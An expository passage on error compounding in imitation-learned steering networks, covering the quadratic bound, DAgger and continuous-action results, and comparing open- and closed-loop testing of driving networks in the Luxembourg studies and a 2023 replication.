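Until its first mistake, the network visits only states that the expert would also have reached, so the probability that it makes that mistake at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$, its error rate at that step on the expert's states. After the mistake, the proof assumes the worst case, a cost of 1 at each of the remaining steps, of which there are at most $T$. The extra cost is therefore at most $T$ times the sum of all the $\varepsilon_t$. That sum is $T\varepsilon$, so the bound is $T^2\varepsilon$.

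For a 30-second run at 20 frames per second, $T$ is 600. A network that differs from the expert in one frame out of a thousand would make 0.6 mistakes per run on average if mistakes did not affect later frames. But the bound allows an expected extra cost of up to 360, equivalent to more than half of the run.

A network can do this badly on a road that forks at the first frame. Suppose it takes the wrong branch with probability $T\varepsilon$ and copies the expert perfectly on the correct branch. Its average error on the expert's frames is only $\varepsilon$, since the fork is one frame among $T$. But if it never recovers from a wrong turn, its expected cost is $T\varepsilon \times T$. So without further assumptions, nobody can prove a better bound from the error rate alone.

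In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) suggests thinking of $T$ as the length of time over which one mistake can go on having effects. If a car returns to the centre of its lane within three seconds of a mistake, $T$ is 60 frames at 20 frames per second, even on an hour-long drive.

The bound and the bicycle example both contain a square, but for different reasons. In the bicycle example, a constant steering error produces a displacement that grows with the square of time, because steering changes the heading and the heading changes the position. The theorem contains no vehicle model, and its square comes from multiplying the chance of a first mistake by how long its consequences last.

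### Training on the network's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert drives, and a first network trains on the recording.
2. The network drives. For each state that it reaches, the expert gives the action they would have taken, but the car doesn't carry it out.
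3. The new frames join the old ones, and a new network trains on all of them.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the developer keeps the network that performs best.

The recording now contains the states that result from the network's own mistakes, together with the expert's way out of them.

The matching bound uses two quantities. The error rate $\varepsilon$ now refers to the states that the network itself reaches, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then

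$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon.$$

We can derive the bound by giving the network control of one more step at a time. First the network drives one step and the expert drives the rest, then the network drives the first two steps, and so on until it drives all $T$. Each additional step by the network can raise the cost only if the network chooses a different action from the expert, and then by at most $u$. Adding up the steps gives $uT\varepsilon$.

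If the expert can recover from any single mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to the length of the run. In the bicycle example, a 2.5° error in one frame makes the car drift sideways at less than 6 centimetres per second, so an expert who took over in the middle of the lane would have plenty of time to correct it. On a mountain road without a barrier, the expert may be unable to recover from a mistake near the edge. In that case $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

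DAgger doesn't guarantee a small $\varepsilon$. If the network can't copy the expert on the wider range of states, its error stays high. A developer can at least see that error in the training results, whereas low error on the expert's own frames can hide the problem.

Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off anywhere. The controller was a linear function of a 25 × 19-pixel image and updated the steering five times a second. When it was trained only on a human player's laps, the kart kept falling off, and adding more laps, up to 20, didn't help because they were all very similar. With DAgger and one new lap of about 1,000 frames per round, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never after 15.

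Bagnell reports that the ordinary method failed three or four times per lap. He adds that its error on held-out laps was close to its error on the training laps, and that a linear function was adequate for the task. An open-loop test on new laps by the same player would therefore have given little warning of these failures. The result comes from one track in a game and a very simple controller, but it shows the effect in a steering task where the designers had ruled out the usual explanations of too little data and too weak a model.

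Later theory is more favourable to ordinary imitation than the quadratic bound. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied networks that output a probability for each action and train on the logarithmic loss, which penalises a low probability for the expert's action. They assumed that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and that the network can represent the expert exactly and uses the same rule at every step. For a given number of demonstrations, the gap between the network's performance and the expert's then grows only linearly with the length of the run. Under the same assumptions, even DAgger can't do better in general.

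This result concerns how well a network learns from a given number of demonstrations. It doesn't help a tester who has a finished network and its measured error rate, because the step from that rate to the total penalty for a run is still quadratic in the worst case, as Foster and colleagues also explain.

### Exponential growth with continuous steering

All of these bounds count how often the network's action differs from the expert's. That works for a choice between left and right, but a steering network almost never outputs exactly the same angle as the expert. Its $\varepsilon$ is then close to 1 even if its error never exceeds a hundredth of a degree. The resulting bound of $T^2$ is uninformative because the cost can't exceed $T$ anyway.

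*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) measures the size of the error instead and finds a worse worst case. It constructs control problems that are exponentially stable both without control and under the expert's control, meaning that the effect of any disturbance shrinks by at least a fixed factor at each step, apart from a possible brief rise at the start. The expert's behaviour is also smooth and predictable. Even so, every learning method of a certain kind has a closed-loop error on at least one of these problems that is at least proportional to $1.05^T$ times the error achievable on the expert's states, up to a ceiling, where $T$ is the number of steps. At that rate, an error doubles about every 14 steps.

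The theorem makes four assumptions about the learner:

- It learns only from the expert's demonstrations and never tries out its own actions.
- It doesn't know how the system responds to its actions.
- Its output depends smoothly on the current state alone, without any memory of earlier states.
- Any randomness in its output is the same in every state.

The proof centers on two systems that look identical in the demonstrations because the expert never moves in one direction. Suppose the learner copies the expert correctly in the other direction. For one choice of the construction's free parameter, each step then multiplies a deviation in the unseen direction by $1.2 + a$ in one system and by $-0.95 + a$ in the other, where $a$ is the learner's response to the deviation. A deviation shrinks only if its multiplier lies between −1 and 1, an interval of width 2, but the two multipliers are always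 2.15 apart. The deviation therefore grows in at least one of the systems whatever $a$ is, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it is in.

In a simulation of such a problem, an ordinary behaviour-cloning network's closed-loop error rose during training while its error on held-out expert data fell. Random actions did better than every trained network because the system was stable if left alone. Simchowitz and colleagues designed the problem to be hard, so the result shows that the two errors can move in opposite directions, but not that they often do.

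The same paper proves that some conditions prevent this growth. If the loop formed by the system and the trained network is exponentially stable, the total error in closed loop is at most a fixed multiple of the total error on the expert's states, however long the run. The same stability explains the half-metre offset in the car example. The exponential growth also disappears if the expert's states are spread widely enough, or if the learner knows the system and considers only controllers that keep it stable. The paper's construction also doesn't apply to some more complex networks, including ones that output a short sequence of actions to be carried out before the next observation.

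### What the theorems mean for lane keeping

These theorems show that a low error on a good driver's frames, however low, doesn't guarantee that the car will stay in its lane unless the tester knows something about how the network behaves off centre. They don't show how often networks with low errors leave the lane, because each theorem describes the worst case its assumptions allow.

Lane keeping also differs from the constructed problems. A car with its wheels straight isn't exponentially stable, because it keeps any heading error and drifts out of the lane. Simchowitz and colleagues have a separate theorem for systems that are unstable when left alone, in which the error can double at every step for any learner. A car left alone doesn't fit that case either, because it drifts at a steady rate, or at a growing rate if its wheels are turned. Its error grows exponentially only if the steering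 makes the deviation worse.

The ambiguity behind the main proof is also less of a problem in driving, because engineers know well how a car responds to steering. Bojarski and colleagues used such knowledge to label their shifted images. A network trained on these images learns from more than the states the expert visited, so it falls outside the theorem's assumptions. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect exponential error growth in such a network, though this doesn't prove that the network's corrections are sound.

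Ul Haq and colleagues attribute cases where a controller with a low per-frame error leaves its lane to accumulated error. This is a reasonable hypothesis, and a tester can check it against the trace. A bias with weak correction produces a slow drift to one side, late correction produces widening swings, and correction in the wrong direction produces a deviation that grows faster and faster. A single large error on a sharp bend can also put the car outside the lane within a second or two, without any accumulation.

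### Measured error growth in robot arms

Two studies from late 2026 used simulated robot arms to measure the error growth that the theorems only bound. The results don't carry over directly to cars, since an arm touches and grips things, but the arms' networks learned by imitation in the same way as the driving networks.

In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added an error about as large as the network's usual error to one action and tracked how far the arm departed from an undisturbed run. He did this across 12 tasks, first replaying the remaining actions unchanged. On a lifting task, the departure at least doubled over eight steps in 69.7% of the demonstration states he tested. Only 21.1% of the same states met that standard over 24 steps. The two runs separated quickly at first and then stayed about the same distance apart, so an exponential curve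 fitted to the first few steps would have greatly overestimated the later error.

However, over 24 steps the error clearly shrank in no more than 5.5% of states in any task. When the network could see the new state and choose again at every step, the error often stopped growing but seldom shrank. For a car, this would correspond to no longer drifting but not returning to the centre of the lane. Goyal disturbed each run only once, so the measurements don't show whether repeated errors add up.

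A lasting sensor error is closer to the constant bias in the car example. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, trained networks on noisy readings of an object's position, which taught them to rely partly on the arm's position. In the demonstrations, the arm's position helps indicate where the object is, because a person steers the arm towards it. This reliance made the networks respond only weakly to a shifted reading in an open-loop test. Once a network controlled the arm, its mistaken aim affected the arm's position, which therefore no longer counteracted the false reading.

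In all 15 networks that met the study's conditions for a fair comparison, a constant 10-millimetre shift in the reading had more effect in closed loop than expected from their open-loop sensitivity, and eight networks followed the shift almost fully. For one type of network on one task, the networks that reacted least to the reading in open loop also performed worst in closed loop. Even with perfect readings, the success rate for this type fell from 100% when trained without noise to 22% when trained with the most noise.

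## The 2020–2021 experiments that ran the same scenarios both ways

A group at the University of Luxembourg tested the same steering networks on the same scenarios in open and closed loop to measure how often networks with small per-frame errors leave their lane. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) reported a first experiment with two networks and 50 scenarios in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, and presented it at a conference in 2020. Their 2021 journal article repeated the experiment with three networks and 90 scenarios, and also searched for conditions under which the two tests agree.

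### Three networks from one competition

Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, the three networks from the Udacity competition, differ in design. Autumn computes the optical flow, which is the apparent movement of each part of the picture from frame to frame, and a convolutional network turns that into a steering angle. Chauffeur combines a convolutional network with a recurrent network, which has a memory and works from the previous 100 frames, or five seconds of video. Komanda has a similar design, but its convolutional part also covers several frames. Autumn and Chauffeur crop the image, while Komanda uses all of it. The competition's training video has 33,808 frames, about 28 minutes of driving, whereas the NVIDIA team had 72 hours.

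Ul Haq and colleagues chose these three because the other public networks they found either made much larger errors or did not fit the simulator. They could not reproduce the competition's published results, which they attribute to differences between software versions. Chauffeur's RMSE was 0.092 instead of the 0.058 listed on the competition's website, and Komanda's was 0.058 instead of 0.048. They used the same versions throughout, so their open- and closed-loop results are comparable with each other, but the Chauffeur they tested was noticeably less accurate than the published figure suggests.

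### Errors on simulated and real frames

So that both tests could use the same scenarios, the team made the open-loop recordings in the PreScan simulator as well. In these recordings the car follows the road, and the simulator calculates a reference angle for every frame from the road's shape. The angles are smoother than a human driver's. The team first checked that a network's errors on such frames resemble its errors on real ones:

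1. They noted which attribute values occur in the Udacity test video, such as sunny weather, and generated 100 random scenarios limited to those values.
2. For each scenario, they searched the real video for the stretch of equal length in which the driver's steering was most similar.
3. They kept the pair if the two sets of reference angles differed by no more than 2.5° on average, which left 92 pairs.
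4. They ran each network on both sequences and called the results consistent if the two MAEs differed by no more than 2.5°.

| Network | Average difference between the MAEs | Consistent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 0.7° | 95.6% |
| Chauffeur | 2.0° | 66.3% |
| Komanda | 0.6° | 96.7% |

In all of Chauffeur's inconsistent pairs, the error was larger on the simulated frames. The team suggests that Chauffeur had adapted too closely to the texture of real images, and that Autumn's image processing protected it from this. Colour made almost no difference, as converting the Udacity frames to black and white changed the predictions by no more than 0.006° on average.

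Ul Haq and colleagues conclude that simulated frames are a reliable substitute for real ones, but their tolerance is generous. The networks' MAEs on the Udacity video are only about 0.9° to 1.4°, so a network's error could more than double on simulated frames and the results would still count as consistent. The tolerance is also as large as the error at which a scenario fails the open-loop test, so a "consistent" pair can contain one pass and one fail. The check used only sunny scenarios with the car in its proper place, whereas the main experiment added rain, snow and fog, and in closed loop the networks also received off-centre views.

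### Ninety scenarios, tested twice

For the main experiment, the team varied all 32 attributes and chose the scenarios by pairwise coverage, so that every permitted pair of attribute values, such as snow and a curved road, occurs in at least one scenario. Three attributes with two values each have eight combinations, for example, but four well-chosen scenarios contain every pair. For the 32 attributes, 90 scenarios were enough. The method gives variety with few scenarios, but it includes unusual conditions far more often than a driver would ordinarily meet them.

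Each network went through every scenario in both open loop and closed loop. It failed in open loop if its MAE reached 2.5°, and in closed loop if the car strayed 1.05 metres or more from the lane centre.

| Autumn | Open-loop pass | Open-loop fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop pass | 13 | 1 | 14 |
| Closed-loop fail | 40 | 36 | 76 |
| Total | 53 | 37 | 90 |

| Chauffeur | Open-loop pass | Open-loop fail | Total |
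|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop pass | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Closed-loop fail | 57 | 15 | 72 |
| Total | 75 | 15 | 90 |

| Komanda | Open-loop pass | Open-loop fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop pass | 13 | 1 | 14 |
| Closed-loop fail | 53 | 23 | 76 |
| Total | 66 | 24 | 90 |

The two verdicts differed in 46% of the scenarios for Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda. Almost all the differences were missed violations. The open-loop test missed 40 of Autumn's 76 violations, 57 of Chauffeur's 72 and 53 of Komanda's 76. It raised only two false alarms, both on the short roads mentioned earlier and with MAEs barely over the limit (2.6° and 2.7°).

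The 2019 experiment produced no false alarms. In its 50 random scenarios, the open-loop test missed 22 of Autumn's 46 violations and 17 of Chauffeur's 41. Autumn's share of missed violations was similar in both experiments (48% and 53%), but Chauffeur's rose from 41% to 79%. Both experiments used the same limits, so the miss rate probably depends heavily on the choice of scenarios and not only on the network.

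### How much an alarm was worth

When the open-loop test did raise an alarm, it was right in 36 of 37 cases for Autumn, 15 of 15 for Chauffeur and 23 of 24 for Komanda. Ul Haq and colleagues write that large prediction errors "always led to severe safety violations". But between 80% and 84% of all scenarios ended in a violation, so alarms raised at random would also have been right about that often.

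The alarms did slightly better than chance. Of Autumn's 37 alarms, 36 were right, compared with about 31 expected if they had fallen on scenarios at random. The probability of doing at least that well by chance is roughly 0.4% for Autumn, 2.5% for Chauffeur and 6% for Komanda. Autumn's alarms therefore carried some information, but the evidence that Komanda's did is weak.

Passing a scenario in open loop was only a weak sign that a controller would stay in its lane in closed loop. Autumn left its lane in 75% of the scenarios it had passed in open loop, compared with 84% of all scenarios. The figures were 76% and 80% for Chauffeur, and 80% and 84% for Komanda.

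Because there were so many violations, the rate of agreement between the tests is also a poor measure of the open-loop test's quality. Marking every scenario as a failure without running it would have matched the closed-loop result in 80–84% of cases, whereas the open-loop test matched it in only 37–54%.

The small number of safe drives leaves the false-alarm rate uncertain too. Autumn had one false alarm in 14 safe drives, which is compatible with a true rate as high as about 30%. Even with the detection and false-alarm rates observed for Autumn, the open-loop test would raise about two correct alarms and six false ones for a network that violated the lane limit in only five of 90 scenarios. The finding that large errors nearly always mean a violation may therefore hold only for networks that usually fail.

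One possible reason for the many failures is that the networks were trained on real video but tested in a simulator. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella addressed this and other objections in their 2023 replication and found that open- and closed-loop failures largely agreed.

### The correlation between error and deviation

Whether a scenario passes or fails depends on the limits the team set. A rank correlation doesn't depend on those limits. It ranks the 90 scenarios by MAE and again by MDCL, the car's largest deviation, and measures how well the two rankings match. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means neither measure tends to rise with the other. Ul Haq's doctoral thesis, *Scalable and Practical Automated Testing of Deep Learning Models and Systems* (2022), reports values of 0.397 for Autumn, 0.369 for Chauffeur and 0.455 for Komanda.

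The 2021 article fairly calls these correlations weak, but it later describes the errors and deviations as "not correlated", which is too strong. If there were no relationship, even the lowest of the three values would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times with 90 scenarios. Scenarios with larger errors tended to have larger deviations, but the tendency was far too weak for a tester to predict one from the other.

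The MDCL's cap of 1.5 metres may have weakened the correlation. If larger steering errors took the car 10 metres off the road instead of two, the MDCL would be 1.5 metres in both cases.

### Errors below 1° and a car outside its lane

The team's example of a missed violation is a sequence of between 60 and 70 frames. In open loop, the network's error stayed below 1° in every frame, so neither the average nor the maximum error came near the 2.5° limit. In closed loop, the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre.

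The team's explanation, accumulated error, is possible even in such a short drive. At 20 frames per second, 65 frames last just over three seconds. In the bicycle model from the previous section, a car travelling at 30 km/h with a steady error of about 0.6° at the front wheels moves 1.5 metres off centre in that time if the network doesn't steer back.

Another possible explanation is that the network's errors became much larger once the car was off centre. The team's plots of the open-loop errors and the car's distance from the centre fit both explanations. A record of the steering angles during the closed-loop drive could help distinguish them.

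The team also uses error accumulation to explain why there were almost no false alarms. This is less convincing, since a network with a large, steady error can still stay in its lane if it corrects well enough, as the controller with the 2.5° bias did in the previous section. The absence of such cases suggests that these networks corrected poorly in PreScan. There were also few safe drives, so few false alarms were possible.

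### Where the 2.5° limit came from

The number of missed violations depends heavily on the open-loop limit. In 2019, Ul Haq and colleagues based their limits on "common sense and experience". The 2021 article kept the 2.5° limit and justified it with the one-metre drift described earlier. That calculation fits a fixed error in the car's heading but not a lasting error at the front wheels.

The calculation's drifting time of 2.7 seconds is also questionable. The team took it from *Driver Reaction Time in Crash Avoidance Research* (McGehee, Mazzae and Baldwin, 2000), which studied drivers' reactions to an incursion at an intersection, in a driving simulator and on a test track. A reaction time makes sense as the drifting time if a person is supervising the car and will take over, but nobody takes over in the PreScan test, so the car can go on drifting until the scenario ends.

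The assumed speed of 30 km/h is the slowest at which the simulated cars drive on normal roads. At 60 km/h, the team's calculation would give a limit of about 1.3°, because the car covers twice the distance in the same time. Applying the limit for 30 km/h at all speeds is therefore too lenient for the faster scenarios.

All three problems make the open-loop test look worse at detecting violations than it might be with a stricter limit. But with a much stricter limit of 0.6°, the constant front-wheel error that produces a one-metre drift, all three networks would fail on the real Udacity video, the kind of recording their developers built them for.

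Ul Haq and colleagues considered halving the limit to 1.25°. They state that this changes the counts in the tables, but not the finding that the verdicts often differ or that the open-loop test is more optimistic. They don't give the new counts, but the existing ones offer some support. A stricter limit can only turn open-loop passes into fails. Autumn has 14 safe drives, so it can never have more than 14 false alarms. For false alarms to equal or outnumber missed violations, the missed violations would have to fall from 40 to 14 or fewer, which would require at least 26 of Autumn's 90 scenarios to combine a violation with an MAE between 1.25° and 2.5°. This is possible, and the miss rate could change a lot even if the open-loop test remained more optimistic.

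The Udacity steering angles run from −1 to 1, and the team found no statement of their unit. They assumed that 1 meant 25° because an earlier study of driving networks had done so. If that is wrong, the limit in degrees is wrong too. The closed-loop results might also change, because the simulator needs a real steering angle and a wrong conversion would make the car turn too much or too little on every bend.

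### The search for rules about when the tests agree

An unreliable test can still save time if testers know when to trust it. If the open- and closed-loop verdicts always agreed on straight roads in dry weather, for instance, testers could skip the simulation there. Ul Haq and colleagues looked for such conditions separately for each network, in three steps:

1. **Attribute selection.** They labelled each of the 90 scenarios "agree" or "disagree". A random forest, a learning method that combines many decision trees, then identified the attributes most useful for predicting the label. It selected six for Autumn, four for Chauffeur and two for Komanda.
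2. **Rule learning.** They generated more scenarios to cover all combinations of three values among the selected attributes, or every combination in Komanda's case, and gave the other attributes random values. An algorithm called RIPPER then derived if–then rules from the old and new scenarios together.
3. **Confirmation.** For each rule, they kept running new scenarios that met its condition until they knew its accuracy to within about 10 percentage points, at 95% confidence.

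For a rule that is right about 60% of the time, the confirmation runs need roughly 90 scenarios to reach the required precision, as many as the whole main experiment. They are the most valuable part of the study because they test each rule on scenarios that weren't used to choose it.

| Network | Condition | Predicted relation between verdicts | Accuracy before confirmation | Accuracy after confirmation |
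|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | Dashed line on the kerb side | Disagree | 58% | 61% |
| Autumn | Curved road | Disagree | 88% | 95% |
| Autumn | All other scenarios | Agree | 65% | 61% |
| Chauffeur | Fog lights on | Agree | 59% | 58% |
| Chauffeur | Straight road with paved surroundings | Agree | 90% | 71% |
| Chauffeur | Curved road | Agree | 70% | 55% |
| Chauffeur | All other scenarios | Disagree | 76% | 76% |
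| Komanda | Rain and no buildings | Agree | 76% | 59% |
| Komanda | All other scenarios | Disagree | 69% | 67% |

All five rules for predicting agreement became less accurate in the confirmation runs, as often happens when an algorithm picks rules to fit a small dataset. The best was 71% accurate, so a tester who relied on it to skip the simulation would accept a wrong verdict in about three scenarios out of ten. Ul Haq and colleagues therefore concluded that open-loop results can't reduce the effort of closed-loop testing in practice.

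The rules also differ between networks, so a tester would have to learn them again for each one. The team connects some of the differences to the networks' designs. Weather and buildings appear only in the rules for Komanda, the only one of the three networks that uses the full image. The rules for the other two, which use cropped images, mostly concern the road and its markings.

Autumn's rule for curved roads is the most accurate. Since nearly all disagreements in the main experiment were missed violations, a disagreement rate of 95% implies that Autumn left its lane on almost every curved road while its average error stayed below 2.5°. A developer could conclude that Autumn can't handle bends in PreScan and would have little need for further simulations to confirm it.

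Chauffeur's rules are harder to interpret. The team suggests that it has more "agree" rules because it handles simulated images poorly, which produces large open-loop errors and so more scenarios that fail both tests. The counts don't fit this explanation. Chauffeur raised the fewest alarms in the main experiment, 15 against Autumn's 37 and Komanda's 24, and its results on the two tests agreed least often. Its errors had also exceeded 2.5° in at least 31 of the 92 sunny scenarios used to compare simulated and real frames, a higher proportion than in the main experiment, which included rain and snow, though a different mix of roads might account for that difference.

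The search was also limited because its rules use only the attributes of a scenario, although the tester also knows the open-loop verdict when deciding whether to run the simulation. In the main experiment, a tester could have counted every open-loop alarm as a failure and skipped the closed-loop run. This would have avoided 41% of the closed-loop runs for Autumn, 17% for Chauffeur and 27% for Komanda, with two wrong verdicts in total. So a tester could skip some runs, but only for networks this poor, and only if they need a count of failures and not a record of how each one happened. Scenarios that pass in open loop most need a closed-loop test, and the study found no reliable way to reduce their number.

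Ul Haq and colleagues extend their findings to all driving networks whose outputs affect what they see next. This broader claim is a hypothesis, because they tested only three networks, which steer but don't brake or accelerate. Later researchers have tried to make the open-loop measure more informative. Aich and colleagues, for example, weighted each error by the network's uncertainty. In his thesis, Ul Haq instead tried to reduce the computation needed for closed-loop testing, using fast approximate models of the simulator to choose which scenarios to run in full.

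## The 2023 replication that found close agreement

Three years after the first Luxembourg experiment appeared at a conference, Stocco and colleagues repeated the comparison with a small radio-controlled car and a simulated copy of it. Ul Haq and colleagues had found that the open-loop test missed almost half of the violations, but in the replication a high per-frame error came before nearly every one. Much of the disagreement probably arose because the Luxembourg team measured the error on recordings of a car that stayed on course, while Stocco's team measured it on images from the network's own failed drives.

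### Three objections to the original experiment

One objection is that the simulated frames didn't look like the real ones. In their preliminary check, Ul Haq and colleagues had matched simulated sequences to stretches of the Udacity video by steering angle, not appearance. In one pair, the real road has a double yellow line on the left and a solid white line on the right. The simulated road has a broken white line on the left, and a shadow hides the line on the right. Driving networks respond to features like these, so two frames with the same correct steering angle can still be very different inputs.

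Another objection, from Stocco and colleagues, is that the reference angles are unreliable labels for the moments before a failure. The angles came from PreScan's autopilot, which has complete information about the road and stays on course. A network that drives badly soon takes a different path and receives images that the autopilot never encountered.

Finally, Ul Haq and colleagues averaged the error over the whole scenario, so a long stretch of normal driving could hide a short, serious mistake. Suppose a recording has 400 frames, and the network's error is 5° in the 60 frames on a sharp bend and 0.5° in the rest. The average is about 1.2°, well below the 2.5° limit, so the network passes even though its error on the bend is twice the limit.

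The objection about appearance has little bearing on the missed violations, because both tests in the main Luxembourg experiment used simulated frames. The objection about reference angles is partly a dispute over what an open-loop test is. Ul Haq and colleagues calculated the error on the simulator's own recording, in which every frame was labelled with the correct angle. But like any recording of someone else's driving, it lacked the view from the network's own path.

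Stocco and colleagues improved the check on real and simulated frames. They drove 31 real sequences by hand, 7,906 frames in all, and translated them into the simulator's style with CycleGAN, a neural network that converts images from one style to another. Each frame and its translation show the same piece of track and share a human steering angle. Depending on the driving network and its training images, the errors on the two versions showed no statistically significant difference in 17 to 26 of the 31 sequences. In the 31 sequences that the team could recover from the Luxembourg data, only one showed no significant difference for Autumn, and only seven for Chauffeur.

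Better-looking frames didn't always bring the errors closer together. For the version of Autumn trained on real images, the MAEs on the real and translated frames were within 0.1 of each other in only 39% of sequences, compared with 74% in the recovered Luxembourg data.

### Four networks on an 11-metre track

The physical car was a Donkey Car, built from an open-source kit that turns a radio-controlled car into a small self-driving one. It drove on an 11-metre loop printed on a mat, with a road 52 centimetres wide. The simulator contained a copy of the car and track. In the training drives, the car reached at most 5 km/h, a speed at which a lap takes about eight seconds. Its camera took 21 frames per second.

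The team trained Autumn and Chauffeur once on human driving in the simulator and once on human driving with the physical car, producing four networks. The training drives included recoveries from near the edge of the track. The networks have the same names as the Luxembourg ones but seem to have simpler designs. Stocco and colleagues describe Chauffeur as a convolutional network and don't mention the 100-frame memory, nor do they mention optical flow when describing Autumn.

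Each network drove in the environment it had trained in, and all four could complete laps without leaving the track. This is a clear improvement on the original experiment, because violations caused by a network's unfamiliarity with the simulator are weak evidence of how open-loop tests work for a competent controller.

Competent controllers rarely fail on a track they know, so the team had to cause failures. It altered the camera images during the drive with 18 standard corruptions, including noise, blur, weather effects, changes in brightness and reduced resolution. Each of the four networks drove once with each corruption, and the car left the track in all 72 runs.

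For comparison, each network also drove one lap without corruption, and the team took 18 safe cases from that lap. Eighteen separate three-second stretches would take 54 seconds, several times longer than a lap at the training speed, so the safe cases must overlap or be much shorter than three seconds. Either way, they contain much less information than 18 separate drives.

### The last three seconds before a failure

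Stocco and colleagues got round the lack of reference angles in closed loop by borrowing them from similar images:

1. They found the first frame in which the car was off the track, meaning that its centre was more than 26 centimetres from the middle. The simulator logged the car's position. For the physical car, another neural network estimated it from the camera images.
2. They took the 63 frames before that point, which cover three seconds. They call this the pre-failure window.
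3. For each of these frames, they searched the human training drives for the most similar image from the same part of the track, which they had divided into five sectors. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the structure of two pictures and gives 1 for a perfect match.
4. They took the human's steering angle for the matching image as the reference, and calculated the network's MAE over the window.

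The network failed this test if its MAE reached 0.1, the same threshold as in the Luxembourg study. An error of 0.1 meant 2.5° in that study but only about 1.6° on the Donkey Car, where a steering value of 1 means about 16°.

On the small car, the replication's open- and closed-loop limits match poorly under the calculation that Ul Haq and colleagues used to match theirs. At 1.4 metres per second, a heading error of 1.6° moves the car 12 centimetres sideways in three seconds, less than half the 26 centimetres to the edge. Reaching the edge in that time would take an error of about 3.5°, or 0.22 on the steering scale. By this standard, the replication's error limit is strict and its closed-loop limit is lenient, which tends to produce few missed violations and more false alarms.

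### Results with the short window and with whole-run averages

With the short window, the error measure and the closed-loop verdicts agreed in most cases:

| Network | Violations with a high error | Safe cases with a high error | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, simulated car | 16 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 34 of 36 (94%) |
| Chauffeur, simulated car | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 36 of 36 (100%) |
| Autumn, physical car | 16 of 18 | 4 of 18 | 30 of 36 (83%) |
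| Chauffeur, physical car | 18 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 31 of 36 (86%) |

The paper contradicts itself about Chauffeur on the physical car. One row of its results table lists two missed violations, but the totals below that row, the reported 86% agreement and the text all imply that there were none. If the row is right, agreement falls to 29 of 36, or 81%, which would not change the overall conclusion.

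Half of the cases in the replication were violations, so a tester who marked every case as a failure would have been right only half the time. In the Luxembourg experiments, the same approach would have been right in at least 80% of scenarios. High agreement therefore means more in the replication, even though its safe cases come from few laps.

Stocco and colleagues also tried the original approach on the simulated car, averaging the error over the whole run and using a human-driven lap as the reference. This approach missed 11 of 18 violations for Autumn and nine of 18 for Chauffeur, and raised no false alarms. These counts come from the paper's table and don't match the percentages in its text. The first Luxembourg experiment had missed 48% and 41%. The team therefore reproduced the original finding with a method close to the original, and its own method detected 18 of the 20 violations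 that the whole-run average had missed.

This is good evidence that the choice of method matters, but it doesn't show which part of the method matters most, because the team shortened the stretch of driving and replaced the reference angles at the same time. The team could have separated the two effects by applying the human lap's angles to the three-second window.

### False alarms when the network drives differently from the human

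All nine false alarms came from the physical car. Stocco and colleagues examined Autumn's four and describe three kinds of situation:

- After a bend, the human had to correct the car's course on a straight because it was going fast. The network steered almost straight ahead, as people usually do on such stretches.
- On a right-hand bend, the human steered at about 0.6, or 10°. The network steered at nearly 1, the maximum.
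- The network began to turn left a few frames before the human did.

The car stayed on the track each time. The team attributes the errors to a difference in driving style. In the first situation, the human's steering was arguably the unusual one, because it corrected for an earlier mistake.

Small differences in timing can be enough to trigger an alarm. Suppose the human goes from 0 to 0.6 at the start of a bend, and the network does the same 11 frames earlier, about half a second. The error is 0.6 in those 11 frames and zero in the rest. The average over 63 frames is just above 0.1, so the network fails, although it may only have entered the bend cautiously.

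False alarms would matter more for a controller that seldom leaves the track. The physical networks raised them in nine of 36 safe cases, or 25%. At that rate, if five of 100 stretches of driving ended off the track, the measure might catch all five but would also raise about 24 false alarms. The true false-alarm rate is very uncertain, because the 36 cases come from two laps and several alarms may have come from the same bend.

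### Why both studies can be right

Averaging can't explain every missed violation in the Luxembourg experiments. In the Luxembourg team's example, the open-loop error stayed below 1° throughout a sequence about as long as the replication's window, so averaging couldn't have hidden a large error.

The difference between the two sets of images could explain it. If the network's errors grew once the car was off centre, the Luxembourg test would have recorded only the small errors on the autopilot's frames, while the replication would also have recorded the large ones.

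Ul Haq and colleagues measured error on the expert's states and found it a poor guide to violations. Stocco and colleagues approximated error on the network's own states and found that it was high before almost every violation. Both findings can hold for the same network because they concern error on different states. The quadratic bound for imitation learning and the bound for DAgger also differ in which states the error is measured on.

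Stocco and colleagues write that their result does not confirm the original finding of disagreement, and that it also applies to the 2021 article, which had not dealt with their objections. They see it as strong justification for research on open-loop testing, though they don't suggest giving up road tests. Their earlier study, *Mind the Gap!* (2021), was less favourable. It describes model-level testing of driving networks as "ineffective in production" because nobody can trace how small errors lead to a failure.

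The replication doesn't support using an open-loop test in place of a closed-loop one, though this is an inference from its design and the team didn't test it. To find the three-second window, a tester must know when the car left the track, and by then the closed-loop test has already produced its result. The images also come from that same drive. An ordinary recording lacks the network's off-centre views, and a tester who has only that recording can't know which three seconds will matter.

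Some of the error may also result from the failure rather than cause it. In one simulated run with fog, Chauffeur steers almost straight while the car is near the middle of the track. By the time its steering has reached 0.85, the car's deviation is 2.13 in the simulator's units, and 2.2 counts as off the track. Few human training images show what to do that close to leaving the track. The team reports seeing errors accumulate in most of the sequences before a failure. An MAE alone can't establish this accumulation, since one wrong turn at the start of a bend could produce the same average.

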